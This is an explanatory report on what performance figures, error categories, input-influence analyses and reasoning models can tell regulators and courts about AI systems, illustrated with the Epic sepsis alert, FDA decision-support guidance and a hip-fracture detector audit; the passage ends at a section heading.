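# What explainability tools can and cannot tell regulators about an AI system's performance

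## What regulators and courts ask of an AI system, and four kinds of answer

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that builds tools for showing people how an artificial intelligence (AI) system arrives at its outputs. People need these tools because developers program most modern systems to learn from data and often cannot say how a system does its task once it has learned to do it, according to *A Risk-based Approach to AI Regulation* (Grieman and Early, 2023). Engineers and lawyers call such a system a black box.

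Before an AI system is used, a regulator decides whether anyone may sell or deploy it (the approval decision). After a crash or a missed diagnosis, a court decides who must answer for the harm (the liability decision). Both may receive the same four kinds of evidence: overall performance figures, a breakdown of the system's errors by type, an analysis of which inputs influenced its outputs, and a simplified account of its reasoning. How much each kind is worth depends a good deal on which decision is being made.

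### Approval and liability

To approve an AI system, a regulator has to predict how it will behave with patients or on roads it has not yet encountered, and has to fix the standard in advance. Lawyers call such rules *ex ante*, and rules that settle fault after the event *ex post*. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) explains that AI attracts both because it is what lawyers call a "credence good", whose quality the buyer cannot know until after the purchase. Approval can also affect later lawsuits. Under earlier rules of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the US, Class III approval could shield a company from some liability claims. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Annex 4* to the AI Act requires a maker's technical file to include the system's "general logic" and the relevance of its parameters.

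In a liability case, a court judges one past event against a standard of what should have happened. Where no contract settles the matter, a claimant in England will mostly rely on negligence, which requires showing that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of the required standard, and so caused a foreseeable loss. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists these requirements in its summary of *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of current law that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed expert group, published in July 2026. The taskforce saw no conceptual obstacle to applying negligence to AI failures, though the Law Gazette reports its view that no court appears to have done so yet.

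Strict liability claims need no proof of fault. The defendant's reasons for acting are irrelevant because it is enough that the defendant caused the injury, as *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) points out. In English law, strict liability for products mostly does not cover software supplied on its own. The European Union's new product liability directive counts software as a product, according to the European Parliament's summary. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025).

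An explanation may also change who is responsible. In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) compare two extreme medical systems, an "Oracle" that gives no explanations and an "AI Colleague" that gives them. They argue that this difference affects how liability is divided between the doctor or hospital and the manufacturer.

### The story that lawyers expect

*Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (Reed, Grieman and Early, 2021) sets out to match what explainability tools can deliver to what regulators and courts ask for. Regulators and courts usually ask what happened, or might happen, and why. Reed and colleagues argue that these questions are about what ought to have happened and how the people involved ought to have behaved, even though they sound like requests for facts.

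One example is a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient. The error alone doesn't prove negligence, since even a doctor who does everything properly will get some diagnoses wrong. So the court asks what information she considered, what she ignored, and how she reached her conclusion. She answers with a story, which the court can compare with what a careful doctor would have done.

The standard for judging a machine's performance is unsettled. In a 2016 crash, a Tesla's driving software apparently misidentified another vehicle as part of the sky. Reed and colleagues write that no human driver ought to make that mistake, but that Teslas driving themselves had until then been in far fewer accidents than human drivers would have been. The software could be judged by individual mistakes or by its overall accident rate. Courts could work out the right measure over several hundred crash cases, but regulators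 cannot wait that long.

Lawyers want an AI system to give what Reed and colleagues call an "Asimov explanation", a narrative of the machine's thinking in the terms people use for their own. The name comes from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), a collection of stories in which robots bound by three fixed laws do surprising things, and human observers infer the robots' reasoning and recount it in ordinary language. Reed and colleagues suspect that proposals to make such narratives a legal requirement are based more on fiction than on knowledge of the technology.

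They doubt that an AI system can supply one by itself, for reasons that depend on the technology. Some systems apply rules, and an analyst can trace the path through the rules that led to an output. But a learning process has usually generated those rules, and the path may be too complicated for a person to follow. It also contains no motives or intentions, which people expect in a story about a decision. Neural networks instead match patterns, and their outputs are probabilities, for example that a picture is more likely to show a moose than any other animal. Even if someone extracted rules from a network, a typical one might concern the colour value of a single pixel, which would not help a judge.

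Explaining in advance is even harder. After an accident there is one path to trace, but beforehand there may be millions, and perhaps no single narrative covers them all. Reed had already argued in *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?* (2018) that analysis after the event can often provide enough transparency if the main aim is to compensate victims. Reed and colleagues conclude that a regulator who insisted on a narrative before approval would in many instances be banning the system.

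Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, were more hopeful in 2017. They recommended that, for now, AI systems meet a standard of explanation similar to the one the law sets for people. They thought this was generally feasible because their standard demanded less. On their reading of US law, a useful explanation answers at least one of these questions: What were the main factors in the decision? Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Why did two similar-looking cases come out differently? Answering them doesn't require tracing the flow of bits through the machine, just as a court doesn't trace the signals through a witness's neurons. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, for example, an investigator can resubmit the application with only the race changed.

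They did expect difficulties. Designers have to plan for explanation and store the data from each decision. A system that takes pixels as input also has no built-in concept of age or hypertension, and the parties to a lawsuit often discover only afterwards which concepts they need.

The two groups disagree largely about what lawyers want to know. If a statute forbids the use of some factor, knowing which factors the system used may settle the case. If the question is whether someone took reasonable care, a list of factors leaves out most of what the court wants to know, and Reed and colleagues are right that it will look for something closer to a story. They propose collecting four kinds of more modest answer.

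An invented example shows what each would look like. A company has built a system that reads chest scans for lung cancer. It gives each scan a score between 0 and 1 and flags the scan for a radiologist if the score passes a threshold. Testers run it on 1,000 scans, with this result:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Cleared | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

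### Overall performance figures

An aggregate performance metric is one number that summarises many cases. The simplest is accuracy, the share of scans that the system sorted correctly, which here is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. A program that cleared every scan would score higher, at 95%, without finding a single cancer. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, warns against relying on accuracy for rare conditions.

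Other measures separate the two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease that the system flags (45 of 50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of people without the disease that the system clears (855 of 950, also 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease (45 of 140, or 32%). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider positive predictive value more relevant in the clinic than sensitivity, because the doctor can see whether the system flagged a patient but doesn't yet know whether the patient has the disease. Positive predictive value also changes with how common the disease is in the population. In a screening programme where 50 people in 10,000 have cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 1,040 flags, of which 45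 (about 4%) would be correct.

All of these figures depend on where the company sets the threshold, but the area under the ROC curve does not. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the system cannot distinguish the two groups, and 1 means it always can.

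A model can rank patients well and still lead to bad advice. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its ranking of 894 women by risk scored 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking, and therefore the score, unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then receive advice against advanced surgery. They therefore argue that statistical measures cannot establish whether a hospital should use a model, because that decision requires weighing the harm of a missed cancer against the harm of a needless operation. Experts often recommend a threshold of a 10% chance of malignancy for ADNEX, which amounts to accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour.

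Reed and colleagues treat such numbers as one factor in an approval decision. After someone is harmed, a court can use them to help decide whether the maker or user breached a legal duty, for instance by putting a poor system into service. But they don't explain what happened in an individual case. A patient whose cancer the scan reader missed can learn from the 90% figure that this happens to one cancer patient in ten, but not why it happened to her. Doshi-Velez and colleagues agree that such evidence cannot be used to assign blame for a particular decision.

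Test results give some evidence of how a system will perform in future cases, although Reed and colleagues write that they give none. That claim is hard to reconcile with their later remark that comparative accident statistics provide some measure of safety. How well the results predict performance depends on how closely the test matches actual use. If all 1,000 scans came from the hospital that supplied the training data, a regulator still needs an external validation, meaning a test on scans from another place or time.

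### Types of error

The next kind of evidence comes from sorting the failures. Suppose that four of the five missed tumours touched the chest wall, and that 60 of the 95 false alarms came from patients with scars from old tuberculosis. Each of these groups is a failure-mode category, a type of case in which the system errs for a shared reason.

Reed and colleagues say that explainability tools can sometimes find such common factors before anyone uses the system, and that the results might help with both approval and liability. They do not elaborate, but a regulator who knows about the chest wall can demand more tests on tumours there, or approve the system with a warning. In a lawsuit, a court could use the same finding to judge what the company could foresee. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the developer of a tool for reading scans may owe the patient a duty of care if it knew, or should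 have known, that errors were likely to exist, to be hard for radiologists to spot and to cause harm. A company with the chest-wall misses in its own test records would find it hard to argue that it did not know about them.

Four tumours are very few, though. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer group just to estimate overall performance with reasonable precision, and this test had only 50 cancers in all. The category also doesn't prove why the system missed any one patient's tumour, which may have touched the chest wall but escaped detection for some other reason. And testers can categorise only the failures they have seen. Reed and colleagues imagine a driverless car in Canada trained to recognise moose and bears. That training leaves open how the car would respond to a peacock, which one of the researchers once met on an English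 country lane.

### Influential inputs

Input-influence analysis estimates how much each input contributed to an output. It can be global, describing a model's decisions overall, or local, describing a single decision. For one of the missed tumours, an analyst might cover small patches of the scan in turn and record how the score changes. If covering the tumour does not change the score, the tumour did not contribute to it. Repeating this over all 1,000 scans gives a global picture of which regions usually matter. Other methods include one that uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, to divide credit for the output among the inputs.

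Reed and colleagues say that, before a system is used, such an analysis indicates which inputs the system is likely to rely on. After the event, it should be possible to say which inputs were influential, though perhaps only as probabilities. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce's drafters suggest that experiments, including simulations that compare different inputs, could help a claimant in an English court prove causation on the balance of probabilities. If the defendant failed to keep the records needed for such an experiment, a judge may draw inferences in the claimant's favour.

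Most of these methods produce post hoc explanations, which come from a separate procedure applied to a finished model. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a simple linear formula, whose workings a person can read directly. Grieman and Early think models this simple are not powerful enough for the complex tasks people now expect of AI. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. Researchers had considered attention mechanisms, components that weight the parts of a text, inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on this.

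They would check for faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be plausible but entirely unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would signal correct answers, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about plausible but unfaithful explanations in court, where a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend along with a convincing but wrong account of how the model made it.

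Reed and colleagues suggest that doctors could look at the parts of an X-ray that an explainability tool highlights and check that the system's apparent rules match their own. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, a radiologist's agreement shows only that the explanation is plausible. A better test of faithfulness is to erase the parts that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. But different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful and would rather ask whether one is faithful enough for a given task or type of input.

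### A model of the reasoning

The most ambitious kind of answer describes the steps a system takes to reach its decision, in order. Analysis of a face recognition system might show that it first locates the eyes and nose, then uses them to identify the shape of the face. An analyst might conclude that the scan reader outlines the lungs, scores the dense spots inside the outline, and flags the scan if any spot scores high enough. A tumour touching the chest wall would fall outside the outline and never receive a score. This would explain the four misses and why covering the tumour in the experiment changed nothing.

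Before use, a regulator could compare such a model with the way radiologists are thought to read scans, and look for gaps. After harm, the model could help someone construct an account of what happened, as Reed and colleagues show with an imagined collision between a driverless car and a pedestrian. But they note that a human interpreter combines the separate findings, so the result is a person's Asimov explanation of the machine. They call the model "the best guess that can currently be achieved". Analysts derive it from sample cases and simplify as they go, so it may hold for some types of case and fail for others. A single chest-wall tumour that the scan reader did flag would be enough to make the analyst revise the model.

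Reed and colleagues argue that courts already accept best guesses as explanations. A driver who says "I thought it was a plastic bag" sounds certain, but memory is unreliable, and the judge in a civil case decides only whether the account is more likely than not to be true. Doshi-Velez and colleagues likewise note that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards. On this view, an explanation of an AI system's decision differs from a person's mainly in that its uncertainty is explicit. Reed and colleagues concede that deciding whether to approve an AI system is harder. There may be more evidence about the machine than about a new driver, but regulators have a lifetime's experience of predicting people and no comparable intuition about machines.

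The comparison with human witnesses is only partly persuasive because the uncertainty comes from different sources. A driver has one memory of the crash, good or bad, while a company can choose among many explanation methods. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that most people who request an explanation have interests opposed to those of whoever provides it, and that post hoc methods are ambiguous enough for the provider to exploit. It concludes that such methods are unsuitable for meeting legal duties of transparency. The person who receives the explanation is also badly placed to object because, as *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) observes, they would be disputing an approximation of the model that a different system constructed. If the patient with the missed tumour sued, the scan reader's maker could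 try several methods and bring to court the heat map that suited it best, while her own expert would need access to the system to produce another.

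## A hospital sepsis alert: what overall accuracy figures showed and missed

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's own organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses, and doctors often cannot be certain until afterwards.

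Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, sells a program designed to give earlier warning of sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert if the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). In Epic's own evidence from three sites, the area under the curve, which measures how well the scores rank patients by risk, was between 0.76 and 0.83.

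Few people outside Epic had examined the model when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They compared its scores with patient outcomes for 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. The area under the curve was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range according to Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts for 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis.

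Epic disputed the conclusions, arguing that the Michigan team's low threshold would be expected to produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed even more patients with sepsis, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. The choice of threshold also does not affect the area under the curve.

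### A thousand hospital stays

In the Michigan results, sepsis developed in 66 of every 1,000 stays. The model's sensitivity was 33%, so it flagged 22 of those 66. Its specificity was 83%, so it raised no alert for 775 of the other 934.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 797 of the 1,000 stays correctly, so a vendor could truthfully report 80% accuracy. A program that never raised an alert would reach 93%. Of the model's 181 alerts, 159 are false. Its positive predictive value is therefore 12%, and staff have to evaluate about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 14 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones.

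At the same specificity, a model that caught 83% of real sepsis cases would find 55 instead of 22, but three-quarters of its alerts would still be false.

Even the 12% overstates how useful the model was, because doctors had already acted on many of the cases it caught. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis whom it flagged had not received antibiotics in time. That is about 5 in every 1,000 stays, or one for every 38 patients flagged. The 12% also applies only if staff evaluate each patient once. If they reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, to find sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would need 109 evaluations for each case, Healthcare Innovation reported.

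### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. The first was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The second combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The 2021 results therefore apply only to hospitals that still use the old version.

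The new version is clearly better. In 2025 Currey and Tarabichi tested both versions in the emergency department of a hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients. The area under the curve was 0.77 for the old version and 0.90 for the new one. Wong and colleagues then followed 227,091 visits at four health systems, where the new version produced the live alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. Across the four systems, the area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. This time the results supported Epic's own figures, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86.

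For each health system, the researchers found the threshold at which the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Area under the curve | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
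| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best area under the curve, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. At Michigan, the share of correct alerts was hardly higher than the 2021 figure of 12%, although the new version caught far more of the cases. The two studies defined sepsis differently. Staff who followed up every alert would need to check 21 to 35 alerts on average, depending on the health system, to find one case of sepsis within 12 hours.

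These results may somewhat overstate the alert's performance. The researchers counted an infection as suspected if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, making the patient more likely to be counted as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem but found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived. They also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on such patients' scores. At Michigan, this exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis cases.

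### Why one model has so many figures

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results covering more than 900,000 cases for only the first version of the sepsis alert and found an area under the curve of 0.65. Almost all of the variation between hospitals (99.7%) was beyond what chance would explain. Several choices that readers rarely see can substantially change the headline figure.

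One is the definition of sepsis. Epic developed the first version using billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured the effect directly. They ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions:

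| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The software and the patients were the same in every row, so a vendor could accurately quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85.

Timing matters at least as much. In its development data, Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh told the University of Michigan that the model had in effect learned to predict the cases doctors noticed, at the time they noticed them, although doctors miss some cases. The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already spotted the infection. When Kamran and colleagues (2024) kept only the scores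 from before treatment, the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas.

The second version does better on this check, though how much better depends on the method. Wong and colleagues moved the prediction deadline back to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, and the area under the curve dropped by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues saw no drop under Sepsis-3 when they kept only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Their conclusion that performance did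 not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis seems generous.

The mix of patients can also raise an average. In the Massachusetts study, about two-thirds of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with pneumonia and falling blood pressure. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the area under the curve was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all patients. Wong and colleagues also suspect that the model is better at finding infections that patients already have when they arrive than the more complex ones that develop in hospital.

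Researchers must also choose whether to count patients or individual predictions. Most count patients, using each patient's highest score, but clinicians on the ward receive many separate alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used both methods on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Counting patients gave an area under the curve of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. Counting predictions lowered these figures to 0.62 and 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

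Tuttle and colleagues argue that measuring accuracy per patient is biased in the model's favour. For a patient with sepsis, the usual method takes the highest score in the hours before onset and ignores false alarms from earlier in the stay. For a patient without sepsis, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but these stays are usually short, which leaves little time for a false alarm. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts to spare their staff, but an early false alarm could then silence a later, correct alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the area under the curve fell to 0.53.

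Tuttle and colleagues got 0.62 by testing the version that Epic ships, without retraining it on local patients, so that isn't the model's true score either. Dutta and colleagues, who had retrained theirs and used a different calculation, got 0.84 when they counted predictions.

Hospitals need different alert thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would set the threshold at 14 and Emory at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more patients.

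### What the figures can justify

The external figures give a hospital that still runs the first version strong grounds to replace it, because the second did better on the same patients at all four health systems. A hospital can also use the figures to estimate how many alerts its nurses would face each day and decide whether it can staff the follow-up. They are also the natural evidence for an approval decision. But results varied between hospitals, so no hospital should assume that another's results will apply to it, and Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model locally.

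Even excellent accuracy wouldn't show that the alerts save lives. Epic answered its critics in 2021 with a study from Prisma Health, a hospital group in South Carolina, that associated the system with fewer deaths. In the published version, Cull and colleagues (2023) reported 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after the alerts went live. Dutta and colleagues describe it as the only study to suggest that the Epic model improves outcomes, and they consider its risk of bias high. Cull's team identified sepsis from billing codes and compared the period after the alerts went live with an earlier one. If the alerts made staff look harder for sepsis, staff would have found more mild cases, and the death rate among known cases would have fallen even if the alerts had saved nobody.

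The overall accuracy figures are nearly useless for interpreting one patient's alert. Under the Michigan conditions of 2021, about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. A nurse who receives an alert can't tell from that figure whether the patient has sepsis, or whether the score rose because of falling blood pressure or because a doctor had just ordered antibiotics.

In court, the 33% sensitivity could support a claim that the hospital should have tested the tool before relying on it, but it could not show why the model gave no alert for a patient who died. A hospital that kept using the first version after 2021 without testing it would find such a claim harder to rebut.

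### The software that US law exempts from review

Whether anyone has to produce performance figures before selling such a tool in the United States depends on whether the law counts it as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet all four criteria to escape review:

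1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It allows the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

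The invented chest-scan reader would fail the criteria because it analyses images. The case is less clear for a program that reads laboratory results and vital signs from a patient's record, and the fourth criterion is the hardest for it to meet.

The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Its 2022 guidance had excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion because such software did more than offer a recommendation. The new guidance excludes it under the fourth criterion because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The 6 January text still mentioned time-critical decisions under the third criterion, which the National Law Review said might be an oversight. The FDA removed the mention in the reissue.

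The FDA's reasoning relies on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too much. According to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, this bias grows when urgent action is needed. In one FDA example, software predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against this software, but would if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington considers the overall approach unchanged and points out that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision becomes time-critical.

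One example of a device in the FDA's guidance is software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician. Such software fails the third or fourth criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. But the guidance is not legally binding. Many AI sepsis tools have run without FDA review as general decision support, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026).

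A sepsis tool that goes through review has to supply much of what was missing in 2018. When the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, its order created a device class for such software (FDA, 2024). Makers of software in this class must test it on representative patients whose data were not used in training, justify their definition of sepsis clinically, and report results for each study site and demographic group. They must also study the effect of missing inputs and monitor performance after the product goes on sale. Under these rules, Epic would have had to justify from the start its use of billing codes to define sepsis.

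In April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a tool from Bayesian Health that monitors patients continuously, as Epic's does. In a study of 7,732 stays at four hospitals, it correctly flagged 185 of 233 stays with sepsis (79.4%) and left 89.5% of the others unflagged. The company had decided in advance that the lower end of the margin of error had to exceed 80% on both measures, but for sepsis cases it was 74.2%. The FDA cleared the tool anyway on "the totality of device performance", judging it substantially equivalent to the ImmunoScore.

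Of the tool's 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct. This figure is not directly comparable to Epic's 12%, because Bayesian Health counted flags rather than patients and sepsis was only about half as common in its study. The FDA took the low sepsis rate into account, since doctors use the ImmunoScore only on patients they already suspect of having sepsis. That is a sensible way to read a predictive value, but waiving a target after seeing the result is harder to defend, because targets are set in advance to prevent makers from explaining away disappointing figures.

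### Can a reviewable basis replace testing?

The exemption rests on the argument that a regulator doesn't need to check software first if a doctor can see why it recommends something and is free to disagree. This is reasonable for some software, such as the FDA's example of a program that lists treatments for kidney failure by matching a patient's record to published guidelines. The doctor can open the guideline and check the match, and the evidence for the treatments is in the guideline rather than the program.

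Suppose that a statistical sepsis alert came with a perfect account of its basis: the patient's temperature, heart rate and white cell count, with the weight of each. A doctor could check that the numbers were right and that each one was a plausible sign of sepsis. But the doctor couldn't tell from this account that seven of every eight such alerts are false, because finding that out requires following up thousands of patients.

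Ease of review did not indicate accuracy in the two versions of the Epic model. The first was a weighted sum, which is inherently interpretable, but it performed badly. The second performs much better, although it uses 66 features and a large collection of decision trees that no one could follow at a bedside.

The FDA seems to recognise this, because its recommended "basis" includes evidence about performance. It advises makers to describe the data behind the software and the results of validation studies, and to identify groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable. In another of its examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion because its maker disclosed too little. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases and supplied summary results, but did not disclose which inputs the program used, which variables influenced a recommendation,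 or enough about the data for a doctor to tell whether the results would apply to other patients.

On this reading, the fourth criterion still relies on performance evidence but leaves the doctor to assess it, which is a weak substitute for a regulator's review. A busy clinician is poorly placed to notice that a maker defined sepsis by billing codes or counted patients instead of alerts. A university team had to study 38,455 hospital stays to show what those choices had hidden. Trials are needed to test whether explanations help clinicians catch bad advice. This report returns to that question in the OncoFlow case.

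Reviewing what a model bases its predictions on can still reveal a problem that does not show up in an overall accuracy figure. The first version of the sepsis alert used antibiotics as an input, which gave reviewers reason to ask whether it was predicting sepsis or responding to a doctor's decision to treat it. Finding out how much of its performance depended on those decisions required a test using only scores from before treatment.

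## A hip-fracture detector: sorting the errors into types

The Epic alert's overall figures were weak enough to raise doubts by themselves. A hip-fracture detector built in Adelaide, Australia, had excellent overall figures, but its developers found some of its worst weaknesses only by examining its errors one at a time.

Hip fractures are the second most common cause of hospital admission among older people, and delayed diagnosis can increase the risk of death. Most fractures are visible on an ordinary X-ray, but up to 10% of patients with a suspected fracture need another scan because the first X-ray is inconclusive. The Adelaide team trained a neural network to detect fractures using 45,786 X-rays of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, of which 4,861 showed fractures. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) then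 compared the detector with five radiologists on another 400 X-rays from the same hospital, half of them with fractures.

The detector's area under the curve was 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists. It found 191 of the 200 fractures (95.5%) and raised one false alarm among the 200 unbroken hips. None of the radiologists matched it on either measure.

The comparison was somewhat generous to the detector. The radiologists had no clinical information about the patients, and an answer of "likely fracture, needs further imaging" counted as a miss. When the researchers counted that answer as correct, the radiologists' area under the curve rose to 0.985. The researchers point out that this scoring doesn't reflect clinical practice, where a doubtful answer leads to another scan and a delay.

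They also ran the detector on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The area under the curve was still 0.980, but at the threshold chosen in Adelaide the detector missed 10 of the 40 fractures. Like the sepsis alert, it needed a different threshold at another hospital. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity from 75% to about 97%, but caused false alarms on 12% of unbroken hips. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged that the detector would be clinically unusable at Stanford without such an adjustment.

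### How the audit worked

The researchers then audited the detector using a procedure published at the same time in *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022). The procedure is meant to find the worst mistakes a system could make. Liu and colleagues count even a correct answer as an error if the system clearly reached it in a flawed way, because the same flaw is likely to produce wrong answers later.

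The auditors first write down what the system is for, where it fits into patients' care and what could go wrong at each point. They score each possible failure for severity and frequency. In the hip audit, a severity of 4 meant the failure could injure or kill someone, and a frequency of 4 meant it could happen several times a day. Auditors often add a score for how easily staff would notice the failure, but the hip team left it out because staff could not easily detect most of the failures. The combined score ranks the risks so that the auditors know which to investigate first, but Liu and colleagues warn that it does not measure safety.

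Next come subgroup tests. Some groups, such as those based on age and sex, are already in hospital records. Others require an expert to label the cases, which is slow, so the risk ranking helps decide which labels are worth the effort. For the hip audit, a radiologist defined the types of fracture in advance, by location and by how far the broken bone had shifted. The areas under the curve for the second grouping were:

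| Displacement of the bone | Fractures | Detector | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Mild | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Moderate | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severe | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

When cases were grouped by age, sex or fracture type, the radiologists did better than the detector only on subtle fractures. There were only nine of these, so the difference means little. The detector would have looked safe if the audit had stopped here.

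### Reading the ten errors

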